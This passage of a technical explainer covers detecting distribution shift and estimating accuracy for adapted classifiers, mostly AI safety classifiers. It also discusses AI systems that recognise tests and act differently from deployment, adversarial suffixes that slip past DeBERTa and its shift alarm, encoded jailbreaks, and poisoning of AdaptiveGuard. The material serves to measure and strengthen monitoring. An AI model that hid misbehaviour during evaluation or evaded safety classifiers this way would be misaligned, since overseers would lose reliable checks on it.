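If the best possible classifier can tell the two settings apart with only 52.5% accuracy, the rates can differ by at most 5 percentage points. The classifier must have access to everything the system receives, including tools, files and stored memories.

A developer can estimate this accuracy by training a domain classifier, as in the third section. But this gives only a lower limit on the best classifier's accuracy, and the AI system may detect clues that the developer's classifier misses. High accuracy is therefore strong evidence that the tests are recognisable, but low accuracy is only weak evidence that they aren't.

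The developer can instead adapt the evaluator to transcripts from deployment. This removes the gap between settings, but any misbehaviour in those transcripts has already affected real users. The developer may also need permission to use the users' data.

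## Checking an adapted model with few or no target labels

An operator who adapts a classifier needs to know whether the inputs have changed, whether accuracy has fallen, and whether adaptation helped. Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. The last two cases below come from earlier sections.

| Case | Inputs changed? | Accuracy fell? | Does adapting to the inputs help? |
|---|---|---|---|
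| Users switch to a dialect that the classifier already handles well | Yes | No | No |
| A company rewrites its content policy | No | Yes | No, because the inputs do not reveal the new policy |
| The share of positives rises from 50% to 90% | Yes | No, the error stays at 16% | Yes, label-shift correction lowers it to 7% |
| A network trained on handwritten digits has to read house numbers | Yes | Yes | No, Tent raises the error from 71.3% to 79.8% |

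### An alarm for changed inputs

In the preprint that documented collapsed importance weights, Leong also tested an alarm for changed inputs. The alarm compares a safety classifier's latest 100 or 200 scores with the same number from the start of the stream. For every possible score, it calculates the share of each group at or below that score. It sounds if the largest gap between the two shares, called the *Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic*, exceeds a threshold.

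Each of the 800 runs gave a classifier 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from a shifted set, such as paraphrased harmful prompts or public jailbreaks. The runs covered four classifiers, five shifts, two window sizes and 20 random seeds. The shift alarm sounded in every run. In 86.8% of runs, it first sounded after the shift began and stayed quiet on a paired stream of harmless prompts. The other runs had false alarms, before the shift or on the paired stream. With a window of 100 scores, the average delay after the shift began was about 40 prompts.

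These results show that the scores changed, not that the classifiers became less accurate. The shifted prompts were mostly harmful, so a classifier that correctly gave them high scores would set off the alarm, while one that mistook them all for ordinary harmless prompts would not.

Leong showed this second case in a small test, which streamed 22 harmful prompts in 40 runs. The prompts had suffixes that had fooled DeBERTa, one of the four classifiers. DeBERTa's own alarm did not go off in 38 of the runs, because it scored most of these prompts near 0.01, as it did harmless ones. The test does not give a reliable detection rate, because all 40 runs reused the same 22 prompts and the software cut the suffix off four of them before scoring.

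New kinds of harmless prompts can also set off the alarm. When Leong calibrated it on one source of harmless prompts and then added others, including code and creative writing, DeBERTa's false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating on the mixed traffic lowered it to 2.6%. Real traffic may be harder, because Leong first removed every prompt that DeBERTa scored above 0.5, including 62% of the creative-writing prompts. The false alarm rates in the main experiment may also be too low, because some of the test prompts were also used to set the alarm's threshold.

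### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, estimate target accuracy with *average thresholded confidence* (ATC):

1. Measure the classifier's accuracy on labelled source data that it did not train on.
2. Give each of these inputs a confidence score, such as the probability of the predicted class.
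3. Choose a cut-off so that the share of source inputs above it equals the accuracy.
4. Use the share of target inputs above the same cut-off as the estimate of target accuracy.

For example, if accuracy on the source is 80% and 80% of source prompts have a confidence above 0.7, the cut-off is 0.7. If 65% of target prompts exceed it, the estimated accuracy is 65%. The estimate still holds if the model is right on some prompts below the cut-off and wrong on some above it, as long as the two groups are equally large.

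The table compares ATC with averaging the classifier's confidence. It gives the average difference between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points, after recalibration on source data.

| Target data | ATC | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs collected anew | 0.8 | 6.0 |
| Amazon reviews | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Satellite images | 2.7 | 12.8 |
| Online comments (CivilComments) | 7.1 | 11.0 |
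| Known image classes with new subtypes, four datasets | 6.6–18.3 | 21.6–29.9 |

ATC was better in every row, but its error was 7 points on the comments, the data closest to content moderation, and an error that large could hide a substantial fall in accuracy. New subtypes within a class caused even larger errors, and new kinds of harmful prompt might too.

No method can estimate accuracy under every shift. Garg and colleagues prove that an arbitrary classifier's target accuracy is identifiable only when the target's p(y|x) is too. In the earlier phrase example, half of the source prompts are harmful and 2.6% of target prompts contain the phrase. A classifier that flags only prompts with the phrase could have very different error rates on the same unlabelled data. Under label shift, 10% of target prompts are harmful and its error is 11%. Under covariate shift, nearly half of the target prompts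 without the phrase are still harmful, so its error is 48%.

ATC can also work for one shift but fail when a second change accompanies it. This example simplifies a case that Garg and colleagues analyse. A classifier adds together evidence for the correct label, which is spread evenly from 0 to 4 points, and a formatting cue worth 2 points. In the source, the cue indicates the wrong label for 10% of prompts. The classifier gets half of those wrong, so its error is 5%. Its confidence depends on how far the total is from zero. ATC sets its cut-off at 1 point from zero because 5% of prompts have totals closer than that, which matches the error.

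If the cue misleads on 40% of target prompts, the error rises to 20%, and ATC estimates it correctly. But if the evidence is also weaker, ranging from 0 to 2 points, the classifier misclassifies every prompt with a misleading cue. The true error is then 40%, but ATC still estimates 20%.

Adaptation can make confidence less informative. In the earlier four-prompt example, entropy minimisation made the classifier confident in its wrong answers too. A confidence cut-off set before adaptation would probably overstate such a classifier's accuracy.

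### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, use the share of inputs on which two neural networks give the same answer. Measuring agreement takes no labels. For many shifts, they found that networks' target accuracies lie on a straight line when plotted against their source accuracies, and that agreement rates between pairs of networks lie on nearly the same line:

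Φ⁻¹(target rate) = a × Φ⁻¹(source rate) + b

The *probit* function, Φ⁻¹, converts a percentage into the corresponding point on a standard bell curve. An operator can find a and b from the agreement rates, then put a network's source accuracy into the formula to estimate its target accuracy.

For small photographs with artificial fog, the agreement rates gave a = 0.870 and b = −0.239, so a network with 95% source accuracy would have an estimated target accuracy of 88.3%. The line that Baek and colleagues fitted to the true accuracies gives 87.4%.

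They also developed a version that uses each network's agreement with the others on the target. Its average error was 0.3 to 3.9 points on eight datasets where agreement closely followed a line. On two datasets where it didn't (tissue images and wildlife-camera photographs), the error was about 5 points, compared with about 12 for ATC.

An operator can check whether agreement follows a line before trusting the estimate, while ATC has no comparable check. But the link between agreement and accuracy is only an observed pattern, and it could fail under a new kind of shift. The agreement and accuracy lines also matched only for neural networks, not for other models such as random forests.

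Networks that share a mistake can agree perfectly while their accuracy falls. In the two-rules example, networks that had all learned to follow the script would agree on every target input. This is a particular risk for safety classifiers fine-tuned from the same language model on similar data.

The method needs several networks, but they can be versions saved during a single training run. With such versions, Baek and colleagues had average errors of 2.2 points on one set of small photographs and 3.6 points on newly collected ImageNet photographs.

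### How target labels inflate published gains

Published gains are a poor guide to whether adaptation will help, because researchers often use target labels to choose the interpolation weight, the learning rate or the stopping point. Suppose the source model is 78% accurate on the target, and adapting it with three different learning rates gives 60%, 75% and 85%. A researcher with labels can pick the best rate and report a gain of 7 points, while an operator without labels who picks a rate at random loses about 5 points on average. Choosing settings with target labels also favours more complicated methods, because they have more settings to try and so more chances of a good result.

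*Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2021) examined 49 papers from leading conferences. Of the 35 with official code, 30 selected models using the full set of target labels. Six papers claimed to use one of three label-free methods, but the code for five of those papers used target labels.

Musgrave and colleagues then reran algorithms from 20 papers under the same conditions. On Office31, a set of images of office objects, the source model averaged 81.3%, DANN, an early domain-adversarial method, averaged 86.7%, and the best method averaged 88.7%. Two methods did worse than the source model. The best method's lead over DANN was at most 5.6 points on any one task, whereas papers from 2021 reported an average lead of 15.7 points on the most favourable task.

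Even these reruns used target labels to choose settings. Choosing settings without those labels lowered accuracy by more than the algorithms differed from one another. *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2022), which compared selection methods on a million saved models, also reports that most papers select models with target labels.

Cygert, Sójka and colleagues (2024), in *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms*, found the same problem in models that adapt during use. The table gives accuracy on small, corrupted photographs from 100 classes, where the source model scored 53.6%. AdaContrast trains a network to produce similar features and predictions for altered copies of the same image. MEMO restores the source model after every image.

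| How the settings were chosen | Tent | SAR | AdaContrast | MEMO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All target labels | 60.2% | 60.0% | 64.4% | 61.3% |
| 100 random target labels | 59.2% | 59.3% | 64.4% | 60.9% |
| Accuracy on source data | 59.9% | 59.5% | 64.4% | 60.7% |
| Accuracy on a different corrupted dataset | 59.6% | 45.7% | 63.7% | 61.1% |
| Lowest entropy on target data | 5.3% | 11.7% | 63.7% | 61.0% |
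| Most consistent answers for altered copies | 59.6% | 48.8% | 38.0% | 59.3% |

Choosing by entropy failed badly for Tent and SAR. Both already minimise entropy, and a collapsed network has very low entropy. Choosing by consistency failed in a similar way for AdaContrast. An operator should therefore not judge a method by the quantity it optimises. MEMO was much less sensitive to the choice, but its resets and altered copies require a lot of computation.

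Using 100 random labels came within about a point of using them all. Using accuracy on source data did equally well here, but in the networks described in the second section, source accuracy kept rising while target accuracy fell. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) recommends choosing settings on one held-out set of corruptions and keeping them for other datasets. The fourth row shows results for a similar approach, which worked for three methods but left SAR 8 points below the source model.

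### What a few hundred labels can measure

Labelling a random sample of target inputs estimates accuracy without any assumption about the shift. If a classifier gets 90% of 200 randomly sampled target prompts right, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 200), or about 4 percentage points.

The same sample reveals little about rare harms. If 1% of prompts are harmful, 200 random prompts contain two harmful ones on average and have a 13% chance of containing none. A classifier that never flags anything would be 99% accurate. Measuring a true-positive rate of 90% to within 10 percentage points takes about 35 harmful prompts, which means labeling roughly 3,500 random prompts.

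An operator who only needs to know whether adaptation helped can use fewer labels by sampling only prompts on which the source and adapted models disagree. With two classes, exactly one model is right on each of these prompts. Suppose the models disagree on 600 of 10,000 prompts, and the adapted model is right on 65 of 100 randomly chosen disagreements. The estimated gain in accuracy is 6% × (65% − 35%) = 1.8 points, with a margin of error of about 1.1 points. Labelling 100 prompts from the whole pool would give a margin of about 5 points, too wide to detect the gain. This method doesn't measure how often both models are wrong.

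Labelling flagged prompts is an efficient way to measure how many flags are correct, but it doesn't measure how many harmful prompts the classifier missed. Suppose 100 of 10,000 prompts are harmful, and the classifier flags 80 of them along with 100 harmless ones. A sample of 100 flagged prompts would contain about 44 harmful ones, while a sample of 100 unflagged prompts would probably contain none. Finding none in 100 is consistent with about 3% of unflagged prompts being harmful, or nearly 300 missed prompts. The sample therefore couldn't rule out a true-positive rate as low as about 20%, even though the actual rate is 80%.

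A second model's scores can help the operator find suspicious prompts among those the first model passed. To estimate overall rates from a sample chosen this way, the operator needs to give every prompt a known, non-zero chance of selection and weight each label by the inverse of that chance.

Prediction-powered inference uses human labels to correct a judge's pass rate. It failed in the third section because the labels came from a calibration set with a different pass rate from the target's. If the labels come from a random sample of the target, the corrected pass rate is right on average.

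The judge helps more when it disagrees with people less often. With 10,000 responses, 200 human labels and a true pass rate of 50%, the human labels alone give a margin of error of 6.9 points. Adding the earlier judge, which passes 90% of correct responses and 30% of incorrect ones, lowers the margin only to 6.1 points. A judge that disagrees with people on 5% of responses, equally often in each direction, would lower it to 3.3 points.

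When harms are rare, adding even a good judge can make the estimate less precise. If 1% of responses are harmful, 200 human labels give a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points. Adding a judge that is wrong 2% of the time raises the margin to about 2 points, because the judge's errors vary more than the labels do.

### Training on a few labelled positives

Musgrave and colleagues argue that anyone with target labels should train on them instead of using them only to select a model. But labels used for training can't also provide an unbiased evaluation of the model, so the operator has to divide them between training and evaluation.

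In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) trained probes to detect spam emails and dishonest answers with only 1 to 10 positive examples. They compared training sets with equally few negatives to sets with many more (1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonesty). For the five best types of probe, the extra negatives raised the average AUROC by 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on dishonesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the extra negatives made almost no difference. Harmless examples are usually plentiful in monitoring, so this gain is easy to get.

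The gain from extra negatives did not transfer reliably from email to text-message spam. On text messages, the extra negatives raised the email probes' AUROC by 0.012 but lowered the share of spam caught at a 1% false-positive rate by 3.1 percentage points. A developer could therefore see a higher AUROC and still catch less spam at the threshold in use.

Tyagi and Heimersheim also had a language model write extra positive examples. Doubling the number of spam examples this way helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones. Using generated examples to increase the number tenfold or more reduced performance, possibly because the probes began to learn the language model's style.

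These results probably overstate how well the best probes would work in practice. The researchers used test results to identify the five best types, and an operator would not have those results. Also, half of the test examples were positive. If only 1% of inputs are positive, a probe that catches 50% of positives at a 1% false-positive rate will be wrong in about two of every three flags.

### Updates from unusual prompts

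*AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) updates a small safety classifier when it receives unusual prompts. The system measures how far a prompt's features are from those of the average safe prompt and the average unsafe prompt, adjusting for how much the features normally vary. If both distances exceed a threshold, the system uses the prompt to train a small set of additional parameters.

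The researchers tested ten types of jailbreak, including prompts in code, in Zulu and in Base64, an encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits. AdaptiveGuard flagged 95.5% of the jailbreaks as unusual. It reached its best detection rate on held-out jailbreaks of the same type after a median of two training prompts, compared with four for Llama Guard. Its F1 score on ordinary prompts stayed at about 85%.

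Every prompt in the update stream was a real jailbreak, so a system that treated everything unusual as unsafe would have scored perfectly. The test doesn't show what happens when harmless users write in Zulu or paste Base64 into a prompt. The classifier may learn to block the language or encoding itself, as the early multilingual classifier in the first section did with Chinese. The F1 score on ordinary English prompts would not reveal this. An attacker could also poison the system by sending unusual but harmless prompts until it blocked similar prompts from other people.

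Having people label a sample of unusual prompts before each update would reduce both problems. Since AdaptiveGuard needed few examples to learn most attacks, the labelling might not delay its updates much.

### Adapting, abstaining or keeping the source model

Labels on disagreements can guide the choice between models. In the example above, the adapted model is more accurate overall, but it is still wrong on about 35% of the disputed prompts. Sending a prompt to a human reviewer is worthwhile if

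probability of error × cost of an error > cost of a review

If an error is 20 times as bad as having a person review a prompt, the classifier should abstain whenever its probability of error exceeds 5%. People would then review all the disputed prompts, which make up 6% of the traffic. The classifier could decide the rest if its error rate on a random sample of them is clearly below 5%. If missing a harmful prompt is worse than wrongly flagging a harmless one, passed and flagged prompts need separate error limits.

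Abstaining is only as reliable as the rule that triggers it. A rule based on confidence misses errors that the model makes with high confidence, and the collapsed weights in Leong's work disabled adaptation in an abstention system without warning. Sending a fixed share of randomly chosen prompts to reviewers would catch some errors that neither confidence nor disagreement exposes.

Without labels, the best reason to adapt a model is a known cause of the change that matches the method's assumption, such as a new microphone for mean matching or an outbreak for label-shift correction. An alarm that scores have changed is not enough, because the same change can have causes that call for opposite corrections. If the cause is unknown, an operator who keeps the source model at least knows how it behaves on familiar inputs.

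An operator who adapts a model can run a frozen copy of the source model alongside the adapted one. If the two suddenly start disagreeing more often, the operator can switch back to the source model while people label a sample of the disagreements.
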